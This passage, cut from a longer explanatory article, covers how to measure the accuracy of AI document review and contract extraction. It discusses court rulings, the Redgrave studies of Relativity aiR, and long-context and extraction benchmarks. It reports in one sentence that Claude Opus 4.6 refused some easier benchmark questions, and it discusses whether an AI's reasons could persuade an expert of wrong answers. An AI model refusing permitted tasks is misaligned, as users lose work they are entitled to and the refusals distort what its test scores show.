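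A correlation of 0.1 is realistic. It is about 0.13 in the earlier example, where the system did much worse on suppliers' forms than on the company's template. Checking 59 answers chosen at random from that whole table gives a 5% to 6% chance of seeing no mistakes. Checking 59 answers from only three randomly chosen contracts, with every answer from the first two and nine from the third, raises that chance to about 29%.

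Checking whole contracts can still save time, because most of the work is reading. Of 59 answers scattered across contracts, about 41 would be "not found", and checking those would take about 20 hours. Reading eight contracts takes about four hours, plus the time to answer 25 questions about each. But if one contract in ten is a bad scan, a sample that small has a 43% chance of including no bad scans.

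Clustering by contract is not a problem within a single column, because each contract supplies only one answer to that column. A reviewer who answers all 25 questions about 100 randomly drawn contracts gets a sample of 100 for every column. The design effect matters when the reviewer pools the columns and reports one error rate for the whole table. Answers within a column can still be somewhat dependent, since contracts from the same supplier often share wording that the model misreads in the same way.

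### Where US courts stand on generative AI review

The tests above predate language models that could review documents on their own. In January 2026, *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, a LegalTech News article by Winston & Strawn lawyers, reported that no court had yet declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents are responsive. It predicted that people would keep making those decisions through 2026.

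The first ruling came less than six months later in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in the Northern District of California. LinkedIn used Relativity aiR, a tool in which a language model decides whether each document is responsive. People checked only samples of its decisions. Andrew Peck (2026) calls the ruling the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness, in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*. Peck was the judge who issued the first opinion approving technology-assisted review, in 2012.

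"Accept" may be a little strong. Neither the plaintiffs nor the court challenged the use of AI itself, as Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* points out. The ruling also does not bind other courts, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rates and the number of people checking the AI. Courts in the district order a party to reveal how it searched only if the other side can point to a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had only the number of documents in the set LinkedIn was targeting, 204,444, which Beeler found insufficient. The standard is hard for the requesting side to meet because error rates and elusion estimates are among the few things that could reveal a deficiency.

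Beeler also let LinkedIn use 25 search strings to narrow the collection before applying the AI. The plaintiffs had objected that this would remove responsive documents, but they had not shown that the strings were too narrow. The volume of LinkedIn's data also weakened their objection, because two employees alone had more than 800 gigabytes. As in Forrest's example, a good recall figure for the AI would not account for documents that the search strings had already excluded.

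Parties can get much more by agreement. On July 7, 2026, a week after Beeler signed the LinkedIn order, another magistrate judge in the district approved a protocol that the parties in *James v. Cerebras* negotiated. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the protocol requires logs of how the prompts changed, a sample of the discarded documents at 95% confidence, and an elusion rate of no more than 3%. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes from the two cases that lawyers should negotiate for this information at the start, because a court is unlikely to order it later.

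That seems right, but the 3% limit is a weak safeguard by itself. In a collection where 2% of the documents are responsive, an AI that rejected every document would have an elusion of 2% and meet the limit, even though its recall was zero. A party negotiating such a protocol would do better to ask for a recall estimate based on all the documents. The parties took a step in that direction in *EEOC v. Tesla*, a case brought by the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* quotes their agreement to seek a statistically sound way of measuring recall if AI replaces lawyers in deciding what is responsive.

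There is still no standard test for whether a document review has succeeded. Ahmadia and colleagues note that federal courts have not described success often enough or in general enough terms. In July 2026, the parties in a case involving the healthcare payments company Zelis told the court in a *Joint Status Report* (2026) that they disagreed about how to validate technology-assisted review, among other things.

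Courts may be stricter when an expert witness relies on AI. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (December 2, 2026) describes a ruling about an expert whose team used AI prompts to choose which documents she would review. Federal rules require experts to disclose the basis for their opinions, and a district judge held that the prompts were part of that basis, but her team had not kept a complete record of them.

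## The 2026 Redgrave study: an AI reviewer, a human team and a quality check that failed

In June 2026, about three weeks before the LinkedIn ruling, the law firm Redgrave LLP published a test of Relativity aiR for Review, the AI tool LinkedIn had used. The working paper, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, compared the tool with a team of 24 human reviewers. Robert Keeling, who co-wrote the paper and had defended human review against Grossman and Cormack in 2020, reports in *Results Are In* that the AI found 88% of the responsive documents and the team found 64%. But the reviewers' own quality check had put the team's recall at 100%.

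The 45,004 documents came from a public archive of Mallinckrodt, the drug company in the Rockford case. Mallinckrodt faced hundreds of lawsuits over its opioid painkillers and agreed in 2021 to a settlement plan that required it to release 1.4 million internal documents, according to *Diverting Data and Drugs*. A document was responsive in the Redgrave study only if it contained evidence that someone had followed, broken or recklessly ignored federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Reviewers therefore had to apply a legal rule as well as recognize a topic, because an email about opioid sales was not enough by itself.

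aiR for Review gives a language model written instructions much like those a human reviewer gets, and returns a label for each document with reasons and citations. This took one lawyer 18 hours. The human team used active learning, a form of technology-assisted review in which the software keeps choosing which documents people should read next and learns from each decision. The team worked 1,123 hours over seven business days. The reviewers worked for Cimplifi, a document-review company, and did not know they were part of a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026).

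An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's scores or reasons. The expert marked 73 as responsive, according to Neil Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a critique in the trade publication Legal IT Insider. The counts in this table are calculated from that number and the published percentages.

| | AI | Human team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
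| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| 95% confidence interval for recall | 78% to 93% | 53% to 74% |
| Documents marked responsive in the sample | about 220 | about 120 |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Working hours | 18 | 1,123 |

Both recall figures are rough because there were only 73 responsive documents. The gap between them is more certain because the AI and the team judged the same documents. In the worst case for the AI, the team would have found all nine documents that the AI missed, and the AI would have found 26 that the team missed. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time.

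But this was only one team, and its 64% falls well within the 25% to 80% range of the human reviewers in the 2009 TREC data. Cameron therefore objects to the title of the authors' Law.com article, *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*, because the AI beat one active-learning review, not technology-assisted review in general. "Nearly expert" is also generous, because the AI came fairly close to the expert on recall but marked about three times as many documents as responsive.

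Removing those extra documents takes time. The AI would have marked about 9,900 documents in the whole collection as responsive, far too many for a lawyer to have read in 18 hours. Reading them at a minute each would add 165 hours, but the total would still be only about a sixth of the team's 1,123 hours.

### Why the team's check reported 100%

The team checked its work in the usual way, by sampling documents it had set aside, and concluded that it had missed nothing. Cameron blames the way active learning handles reviewers' mistakes. The error can arise like this:

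1. A reviewer reads a responsive document and marks it not responsive.
2. The document drops out of the set that the party will hand over, and the software learns from the wrong decision.
3. The software ranks similar documents lower, so reviewers may never see them.
4. Reviewers come across fewer and fewer documents they consider responsive, and the team stops.
5. The team samples the unread documents. The document from step 1 is not among them. Some similar ones may be, but a checker who misunderstands the legal test in the same way will reject them again.
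6. The checker finds no missed documents. The team divides the number it found by that number plus zero and gets a recall of 100%.

The team missed an estimated 1,200 responsive documents, a figure scaled up from the expert's sample. If reviewers had read and rejected all of them, none would have been in the unread pile, so the team could have checked that entire pile and still reported 100%.

Bad luck is a much less likely explanation. About 3% of the documents the team rejected or left unread were responsive. An expert checking a random 150 of those documents would have had only a 1% chance of finding no responsive ones.

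The authors exposed the error by having an expert outside the team read a sample drawn from the whole collection. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend the same approach for reviews that combine several methods. In their example, senior lawyers who took no part in the review read 1,600 randomly chosen documents, find 400 that are responsive, and estimate recall to within about three percentage points. Only about 7% of the documents in the Redgrave collection were responsive, so finding 400 there would mean reading nearly 5,500.

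In a lawsuit, the other side would struggle to discover such an error, because a party whose own check shows 100% recall has no evidence of a failure that it could disclose. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) explains that the LinkedIn court wanted concrete evidence of failure before it would question a review.

The same thing can happen with the 400 supplier contracts. Suppose an employee reads the first few and decides that a clause about "assignment by operation of law" is unrelated to change of control. The employee adds this to the AI's instructions, and the AI answers "not found" for every contract that uses that wording. When the employee checks a random sample of those answers, they will all look right to the employee.

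### How complete the expert was

After the blind review, the expert reviewed again 151 documents that the AI had marked responsive and he had not. This time he could see the AI's reasons and citations. He changed 10 to responsive, moved 6 to borderline and left the other 135 unchanged.

If all ten changes were right, the sample had at least 83 responsive documents, and the expert had found only 73 of them, or 88%. Cameron points out that 88% may still be too high, because the expert rechecked only documents that the AI had marked responsive. Nobody rechecked the roughly 770 documents that both had rejected.

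With the ten changes included, the AI's recall rises only slightly, from 88% (64 out of 73) to 89% (74 out of 83). Its precision rises from 29% to about 34%. The team's recall could be from 57% to 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found. But if 1% of the 770 unchecked documents were also responsive, the AI's recall would fall to about 81%. Rechecking only the disagreements can therefore make the AI look better than it is, because it misses the mistakes that the AI and the expert share.

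The expert may also have wrongly marked some irrelevant documents as responsive. If he did this with 1% of them, about 9 of the 73 he marked responsive would be errors. A flawless reviewer would then find only 64 of the 73 and get the same 88% as the AI. There is no evidence that this happened, but nobody tested whether he would have changed any of those 73 decisions after reading the AI's reasons.

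The headline comparison uses the blind answers, so the second look did not tilt it toward the AI.

### Correction or persuasion?

Keeling thinks the AI helped the expert catch responsive documents that he had missed. The expert rejected the AI's view in most cases, which Keeling takes as a sign that the expert did not simply defer to it. Cameron replies that no second expert judged the ten changes, so the AI's reasons may have been right or merely convincing. He sees a risk of automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output too lightly, which polished writing can make worse.

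Some of the ten were probably real misses. Professionals overlook plainly responsive documents, as Grossman and Cormack found when they reread the TREC decisions. The expert kept his original decision on 135 documents, which shows that he didn't readily defer to the AI, but not that he was right about the other 16. The AI's reasons may also have made little difference. People sometimes change their minds when they reread a difficult document, and the study had no comparison group in which the expert reread documents without the AI's help.

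Cameron suggests running the test in both directions, with an independent expert above the first one. A fuller version could start with an expert marking a few thousand documents blind. Researchers would then collect the documents on which the expert and the AI disagreed, including those that only the expert considered responsive, and add some on which they agreed. They would assign each document at random to one of three conditions:

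- The expert rereads the document with no help.
- The expert rereads it with the AI's actual reasons.
- The expert rereads it with an argument that the AI wrote on request for the opposite answer.

Several other experts, who never see the AI's arguments, would decide the correct answer for each document. If the first expert moved toward those answers more often after reading the AI's actual reasons than after rereading alone, the reasons would be helping to correct real mistakes. If the arguments written on request often moved the expert away from the correct answers, the AI could persuade people of false things.

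The test would need to be much larger than Redgrave's. If the independent experts agreed with 8 of 10 changes, the confidence interval for the share of changes that were real corrections would still run from 49% to 94%.

According to Cameron, the working paper recommends showing the AI's reasons to the people who check its work. This may help them find mistakes, but a checker who sees the AI's answer first can no longer measure its accuracy independently. Someone checking contracts can avoid this by writing down their own answer before opening the AI's. A colleague can then settle any disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI.

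### The study's ties to Relativity

Relativity makes both aiR for Review and the active-learning software that the human team used, so whichever side did better would be using a Relativity product. The company published Keeling's article on its blog and offers the full study as a download. On the download page, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, Relativity calls the study independent and leads with the 98% reduction in review hours.

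Relativity had also worked with Redgrave Data on an earlier study of AI review. In *Beyond the Bar*, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 in a live legal matter and reported 96% recall and 60% precision.

Cimplifi describes itself as a neutral participant, but its reviewers worked under Redgrave's supervision, so the same law firm oversaw the human review and wrote up the comparison. The study had some protection against bias because the expert worked blind and the authors counted close calls against the AI. The results would be more convincing if people with no connection to Relativity repeated the study, with the human team using another company's software.

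### A second study, on documents from a real subpoena

Keeling and three colleagues at Redgrave also tested aiR for Review on documents from a client's closed case (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*). The client had received a subpoena from a regulator, and lawyers had already reviewed its documents. The researchers took a sample of 1,600 emails and attachments that covered a range of employees and document types. They refined the AI's instructions on two batches of 50 documents before running it on the full sample. They believed the tool was using GPT-4o from May 2024, which is now an old model.

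Two lawyers who had led the original review provided the reference answers. They were told not to defer to the AI or to the earlier reviewers. Each read a different half of the sample, so the study could not measure how often they would have disagreed.

| AI's label | Documents | Actually responsive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not responsive | 600 | 10 |
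| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

Recall was 84% (469 of 559) and precision was 85% (469 of 554). An early excerpt from the article gave recall as 89%. If a party also hands over the borderline documents, recall rises to 96% but precision falls to 58%.

Recall would have been much higher, at 469 out of 479 (98%), if the researchers had counted only the documents that the AI labeled responsive or not responsive. They were right to include the others, because a responsive document labeled "borderline" is still missed if nobody reads it. Likewise, writing "unclear" in the difficult cells of a contract table should not improve the table's score.

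Files that the software cannot handle also need separate attention. Of the 16 documents that produced errors, 9 were responsive, a higher share than in the sample as a whole. Before drawing the sample, the researchers excluded about 6% of the documents because they had no text, too little text or too much. If the excluded documents were as likely to be responsive as the rest and nobody reviewed them, recall for the whole collection would be about 79%.

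Precision was much higher than the 29% in the Mallinckrodt test, mostly because a larger share of the documents were responsive. The share was about 35% in the subpoena sample, compared with 7% in the Mallinckrodt sample. At the error rates from the Mallinckrodt test, precision would have been about 74% if 35% of the documents had been responsive. A company therefore shouldn't expect a tool's advertised precision to hold for a clause that only a few of its contracts contain.

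The AI did less well at sorting documents by issue. One issue covered only documents from 2023, but the AI had no access to the dates in the documents' metadata. Only 17 of the 93 documents it tagged for that issue belonged there. For another issue, the counts give a recall of 89% and a precision of 64%, though the article's table appears to have switched the two. The AI also did poorly on an issue whose evidence was mostly in spreadsheets and charts.

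The AI did so badly on the client's workpapers, a type of document specific to the client's industry, that the researchers stopped after 50. The export had separated each workpaper from the cover page that explained it, and the AI read each file alone. It also could not follow links to supporting documents or see which boxes were ticked.

These problems could easily affect contracts. An order form may use tick boxes to show which services a customer bought, and an amendment may be in a separate file. A newer model will not help if the software never gives it that information.

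### From yes/no labels to values and summaries

Both studies tested only yes/no decisions. Cameron notes that the Redgrave study did not test summaries, chronologies or case narratives, even though lawyers already use AI to produce them.

Part of a contract table consists of yes/no decisions, such as whether a contract has a change-of-control clause. These are much like deciding whether a document is responsive, and the same sampling methods work for both. The 88% recall figure does not apply to contract tables, because the contracts, the questions and perhaps the model are different. Recall could be higher for a clause with standard wording than for the legal test in the Mallinckrodt study.

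When the AI extracts a value, it can find the right passage and still get the value wrong. If it finds 88% of the notice periods and gets 95% of those right, the table contains the correct notice period for only about 84% of the contracts that have one. A reviewer can still mark each value in a random sample as right or wrong and calculate an error rate. But the company has to decide beforehand whether "three months" matches "90 days", and whether a figure is right if it leaves out the word "business" before "days".

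Summaries are harder to score. A reviewer can test whether a summary is faithful by splitting it into statements and checking each against the document. To test whether it is complete, an expert would have to list the points it should contain before reading the summary, and another expert might write a different list.

Citations solve only part of this problem. Cameron cites Maura Grossman's point that a citation can show that the AI used the right document, but not that it interpreted the document correctly. For example, a summary might cite the right clause for a customer's right to cancel on 90 days' notice, but omit that this right begins only in the third year.

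## Tests of models reading very large amounts of text

In both Redgrave studies, the AI judged one document at a time. Many people instead upload a whole folder of contracts and ask a question about all of them, such as how many choose New York law. The model then has to find and tally every relevant passage in a very long text. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks of this kind. Most scored below 50% once the text reached 128,000 tokens, only about a dozen short contracts.

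### How Oolong works

For the main part of the test, the researchers used ten existing collections of short texts that people had sorted into categories. One has text messages labeled as spam or genuine, and another has news stories sorted by topic. They joined enough items from one collection to fill between 1,000 and 4 million tokens, giving each item a date and a user ID but leaving out its category.

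A typical question is how many messages in a text are spam. Others are which user sent the most spam, and whether spam was more common before a certain date than after it. A text of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,000 messages, but each one is easy to judge, and the test excludes the few items that two modest models both got wrong.

If the answer is a category, a date or a user, it has to match exactly. A number earns partial credit:

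score = 0.75 to the power of the error

If there are 40 spam messages, an answer of 39 scores 0.75, 35 scores 0.24 and 30 scores 0.06. The score depends only on how far off the count is, so a model that counts 990 spam messages out of 1,000 also gets 0.06. This probably explains part of the drop in scores on longer texts. A model that overlooks ten spam messages and wrongly includes ten others still gets full marks, but a list based on its work would be missing ten messages.

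These are some of the 2025 scores, as percentages:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 57 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (added later) | 91 | 82 | 62 |

The models had more trouble gathering the right messages and counting them than sorting them into categories. When Bertsch and colleagues put the correct category next to each message, the scores of four models rose by only 1 to 11 percentage points.

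The models sometimes gave no answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output limit on reasoning in 64% of cases. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length, compared with 83% for the older GPT-5, although it got a slightly higher share of its attempts right. A missing answer lowers a benchmark score as much as a wrong one, but it does less harm in practice because the user can see that it is missing.

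One objection to the benchmark is that a program could ask a model about each message separately and add up the results. Bertsch and colleagues accept this but reply that many people just upload their files and ask, which is a fair defense. Still, someone with 400 contracts can avoid much of the problem by asking about each one separately and totaling the answers in a spreadsheet, which will add them correctly.

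### Scores in 2026

Newer models have improved, but they still do worse on longer texts. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 30 Oolong questions at each length. Its score fell from 72% at 10,000 tokens to 48% at 320,000. In *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol scored 64% on 50 questions at 128,000 tokens. With so few questions, its true score could be from about 50% to 76%. Neither test included the GPT-6 models, which may do better.

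Pham and colleagues also wrote harder tasks, one of which resembles searching a set of contracts. The model gets about 120,000 tokens of documents on 160 people and must name everyone who meets three to five conditions. Exactly five people qualify, and many others meet all but one of the conditions. The evidence is scattered and often worded differently from the question. For example, the evidence that someone enjoys fruit might be a remark about watermelon.

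GPT-5.6-sol named exactly the right five people 58% of the time. A model that found each person 90% of the time and never named a wrong one would get all five right in about 59% of cases (0.9 to the power of 5), so the 58% score doesn't mean that GPT-5.6-sol overlooked four people in ten.

### Why finding one sentence is easier than finding them all

The classic long-text test hides one sentence, the needle, in a lot of unrelated text and asks the model to find it. Leading models now do this very reliably. In Sandlund's test, GPT-5.4 scored 93% to 95% on RULER, a set of tasks made up mostly of needle searches, at lengths from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. The same model's score fell from 72% to 48% on Oolong.

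Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, explain the difference between needle tests and Oolong by how the work grows with the length of the text. A needle test has one thing to find however long the text is. In Oolong, almost every line affects the answer, so doubling the text doubles the work. Comparing every item with every other one is harder still. GPT-5 scored 0.1% on a version of Oolong with such questions, with only 32,000 tokens of text. To check whether any of its 400 contracts conflict with each other, a company would have to compare 79,800 pairs.

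Finding every relevant passage is harder than finding one because the chances multiply. A model that finds each relevant passage 95% of the time will pass a test with only one passage to find 95% of the time. If there are 20 passages and its misses are independent, it will find all of them only 36% of the time. Finding them all also requires checking the whole text, whereas a search for a single passage can end once it is found.

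A model's accuracy can depend on how a question is worded, even when the correct answer stays the same. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) hid one matching sequence of words in a list of about 128,000 tokens. They asked for any matching sequence in one version and for all matching sequences in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 93% in the first version to 59% in the second, while GPT-5.4's fell from 95% to 93%. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to improve, but only because it had refused to answer some of the easier questions.

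Near misses lowered scores far more. In a task where models had to find five words in alphabetical order, Jain and Velingker added eight sequences that were almost in order. No model scored above 2% when they scattered these through the text, but Opus 4.6 scored 98% and GPT-5.4 scored 70% when they placed the sequences close to the right answer. Scores fell much less when they used words from real documents.

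The number of items also affects accuracy, even when the length of the text stays the same. When Jain and Velingker used shorter words to fit 60,000 words instead of 26,000 into the same number of tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%.

These tests use artificial puzzles, and models often failed because they ran out of room for their reasoning, so the exact figures don't apply to contracts. But contracts are full of scattered clauses that nearly match the one being sought, such as an assignment clause that looks like a change-of-control clause but doesn't cover a sale of the company.

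A document's position in a long text can also affect the answers. Models from 2023 often overlooked material in the middle. A company can test its own tool for this weakness by placing the same contract at the beginning, middle and end of a batch and comparing the answers.

High scores on other long-text tests don't show whether a model can find every instance of what it is looking for. The best model scores 88.7% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, but that test measures reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

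### The limit on retrieval

Retrieval avoids long texts, but the number of passages it fetches puts a ceiling on recall:

maximum recall = passages fetched ÷ relevant passages

If 120 passages matter and the system fetches only 20, recall cannot exceed 17% (20 of 120), however good the model is. If only 15 of the 20 are relevant, the limit drops to 12.5%. Like the STAIRS lawyers, a reader may still think the answer is excellent, because every passage in it could be genuine and correctly cited.

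In the supplier contracts example, 80 of the 400 contracts have a change-of-control clause. A tool that fetches 20 passages from the whole collection can find at most 20 of those 80, or 25%. If it instead searches each contract separately and fetches 20 passages from each, the limit will rarely matter, because few contracts mention the subject that often. The search could still rank the right passage too low to be fetched, perhaps because the clause is under the heading "Assignment". Before relying on such a tool, the company should ask how many passages the tool fetches and whether that number applies to each contract or to the whole collection.

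Searches often do worse than the limit allows. In *VL-DocIR* (2026), some questions about companies' reports to shareholders have relevant pages in several documents. On average, one search model put 46% of the relevant pages in its top five results, but it found all of them for only 20% of the questions. This may be because pages from the other documents rank too low when most of the words in a question relate to one document. Some of the questions may also be faulty, according to the paper.

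Searching several times helps, but it can still miss many relevant documents. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of AI agents that look for academic papers, the best agent found 41% of the relevant papers when there were 5 to 25 of them, but only 28% when there were 151 to 200.

Bertsch and colleagues tested repeated searching on the second part of Oolong, which uses transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. The questions include how many times the players rolled the dice, and fans had already counted the answers by hand. When GPT-5 could search up to five times and run code, it scored 16 points lower on one episode than when it read the whole transcript, and 18 points lower on two episodes. Each episode was only about 55,000 tokens long, so GPT-5 could read it all. With 400 contracts, the alternative to searching is usually to split up the reading.

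### Reading one document at a time

A system that reads every contract, one at a time, doesn't need a search step to select which ones to read, and ordinary software does the counting. Lincoln and colleagues measured a cost of 15 to 46 cents per contract, at which 400 contracts would cost $60 to $184.

Reading each document separately works poorly when the answer depends on more than one, as when an amendment changes the original contract. Very long contracts also need further splitting, which can cut a clause in half. To avoid this, Sandlund's system reads 200 more tokens at a time until the last item is complete. The legal research system STARA splits statutes along their own divisions. A contract tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs cut off any text that didn't fit.

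In a Recursive Language Model, the model decides for itself how to divide the text. The method of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab works like this:

1. The software stores the text outside the model and tells the model only basic facts, such as how long it is and how it begins.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text and divide it into pieces.
3. The code calls a model on each piece, as many times as necessary, and saves the results.
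4. The model combines the results and returns an answer.

Two tests, each with 50 Oolong questions, compared this method with giving the model the full text of about 130,000 tokens at once. Pham and colleagues also tested mini-swe-agent, a coding agent that lets the model work through files with short scripts.

| Test | Model | Method | Score | Average cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
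| Zhang, Kraska and Khattab | GPT-5 | Full text at once | 44% | $0.14 |
| | | Recursive | 56% | $0.43 |
| Pham and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol | Full text at once | 64% | $0.69 |
| | | Recursive | 78% | $3.70 |
| | | mini-swe-agent | 86% | $0.22 |

The recursive method scored higher in both tests but cost three to five times as much. With only 50 questions, chance could account for some of the gain. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that a typical recursive run was cheaper than reading the whole text at once, but a few runs where the answer was hard to find raised the average cost.

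GPT-5's score on Oolong fell sharply, to 36%, when Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let it write code but not call a model on the pieces. Without these calls, another model, Qwen3-Coder, fell back on keywords, as the paralegals who searched STAIRS had to. On the questions that compare pairs of items, the recursive method raised GPT-5's score from 0.1% to 58%.

Dividing the work can also lower a model's score. On the task of finding five people, GPT-5.6-sol's score fell from 58% to 44% with the recursive method and to 42% with mini-swe-agent.

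In another task by Pham and colleagues, the model must find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict facts in the others. This is a little like finding contract terms that a later document has changed. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 44% of the time when it read everything at once and 92% with the recursive method, at $7.23 per attempt. With mini-swe-agent, it succeeded every time for $0.58, because it put the facts in a table and wrote a script to compare them. With a different set of search tools, it succeeded only 6% of the time.

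Combining the results can also lose information. Sandlund trained a small model to split long texts into pieces of at most 8,000 tokens. On Oolong texts of 40,000 tokens or more, it did roughly as well as GPT-5.4 did with the whole text. But on a RULER task about finding the most common words in a list, its accuracy fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000, because the method it used to combine the pieces lost some of the information. A contract system can avoid this by keeping each answer in its own row instead of having a model summarize the results from each batch.

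### How small losses multiply

An answer reaches the table only if every step before it works. Suppose the 400 contracts contain 1,000 clauses that belong in the table.

| Step | Share that gets through | Clauses remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software can read the file | 98% | 980 |
| The relevant passage reaches the model | 92% | 902 |
| The model extracts the clause correctly | 95% | 857 |

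Recall is 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.95, or 86%, even though every step works more than 90% of the time. This assumes that each percentage covers only the clauses that got through the previous step.

A company usually improves recall most by fixing the step that loses the most clauses. If the share of passages reaching the model rose from 92% to 99%, recall would rise to 92%. If the model instead extracted 99% of the clauses correctly, recall would rise only to 89%.

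When the model reads every contract in full, the second step no longer loses anything and recall is 93%. This assumes the model does as well with a whole contract as with a short passage, but the Oolong results give some reason to doubt that for very long contracts.

A vendor that tests its model on clean text, with the right passages already selected, could truthfully advertise a score of 95%. Recall in the Redgrave subpoena study would likewise be lower if it counted the documents that the researchers excluded.

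### Tests on legal documents

CUAD, a 2021 collection of labeled contracts, has 41 questions for each contract, on subjects from governing law to uncapped liability. Researchers still use it (Liu et al.; Tekin), and it helps show which clauses models overlook. But it tests contracts one at a time, so a high score doesn't show that a system can handle 400 at once. It has also been public long enough that newer models may have seen the answers in training.

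Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared commercial legal tools with lawyers in February 2025. The tasks came from firms in the Am Law 100, a ranking of the largest US law firms, according to LawSites' *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025). On data extraction, the tool Harvey scored 75.1% and the lawyers scored 71.1%. The average for all participants, including the lawyers, was 70.5%. The margin of error was 3.2 points for both Harvey and the lawyers, so Harvey's lead could be due to chance.

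The lawyers' score shows that people also make mistakes when extracting by hand, at least when judged against someone else's reference answers. But lawyers did better at some other tasks, such as redlining (marking changes to a contract), where they scored 79.7% and Harvey scored 65%.

Vals used its own software to score the answers without knowing who had written them, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). The choice of tools was less neutral, because vendors volunteered and could withdraw after seeing their results, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*. LexisNexis withdrew from everything except legal research after Vals had written the report. Vals made withdrawals public, but the published average may still overstate the tools' performance if those with poor results were more likely to leave.

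Among the 2026 tests, the one by Lincoln and colleagues is closest to a real contract table. Its 508 answers labeled by people come from only 24 contracts. Even if a model got a question right for all 24, its error rate on that question could be as high as 12% for similar contracts.

ExtractBench is much larger, with 4,869 pages, and includes legal and regulatory filings. The LlamaIndex product scored 94.4% on documents of more than 50 pages, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did very badly on them. Across all documents, the LlamaIndex product scored 95.6% at 8.1 cents per page, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.5, scored 93.6% at 27.8 cents per page.

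Zhang and colleagues produced the reference answers for many of the real documents by running several AI systems on them and accepting any value on which all the systems agreed, including "no answer". People settled only the disagreements, so if every system overlooked the same clause, the benchmark would count the blank as correct. The long lists don't have this problem, because the researchers generated them from records they already knew. People also checked every field on the scanned forms.

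The benchmark also gives credit for correctly leaving a field blank. That is reasonable, but if 70% of the cells in a contract table should read "not found", a system scored this way could get 70% by leaving every cell blank.

### Applying a score to other documents

A benchmark can help a company choose a tool and decide where to check most carefully. ExtractBench's results, for instance, are a good reason to check long schedules and lists closely. But the company can't use benchmark results to work out how many of its own 10,000 answers are wrong.

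One reason a tool's accuracy on a company's documents may differ from its benchmark score is that the company may have a different mix of documents. Suppose a tool gets 95% of answers right on short contracts and 70% on long ones. If 10% of the answers in the benchmark come from long contracts, the tool will score 92.5%. If half of the company's answers do, it will get only 82.5% right.

The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.6-sol's scores on the memo task ranged from 6% to 100% depending on that software. A company that buys a contract tool because it runs on a high-scoring model still doesn't know how the tool splits files, how many passages it fetches or what it does with a scan it cannot read. The company can learn more by running the tool itself on contracts its lawyers have already reviewed. The files should not contain the lawyers' answers, and the test should include long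 contracts, bad scans and amendments in about the same proportions as the real set.

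## STARA: listing every provision when no one knows the total

Testing an AI on contracts that lawyers have already reviewed means assuming that the lawyers found everything. With laws, there may be no complete list to test against. In 1982 the US Justice Department tried to count federal crimes. After two years its lawyers could only guess that there were about 3,000, and the official in charge later said that even several lifetimes might not be enough to find the exact number.

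Nobody knows how many reports federal agencies owe to Congress. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) cites official counts of 2,500 and 3,359, which measure different things. The 3,359 figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) and covers only reporting duties created by the Congress that sat from 2017 to 2019. The Clerk of the House of Representatives publishes an annual list, which had 5,778 reports in 2024. The Congressional Research Service knows of no search method that would give an exact total.

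Most attempts have relied on keywords. The Research Service looked for passages that contained both a word such as "report" or "study" and a word such as "Congress" or "committee", then read each one. This method misses any duty to publish a report if the provision doesn't name Congress as the recipient. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor, had students search federal law for sex discrimination in the 1970s with 59 keywords. Their final report called the list "extensive, but not exhaustive". *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress* (Marchsteiner, 2021) describes the same trade-off between broad and narrow searches that the STAIRS paralegals faced.

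### How STARA searches a legal code

STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, is a tool from Stanford University's RegLab that tries to list every provision of a given kind in a legal code. The US Code, which holds most permanent federal law, has about 33 million words. STARA works through it like this:

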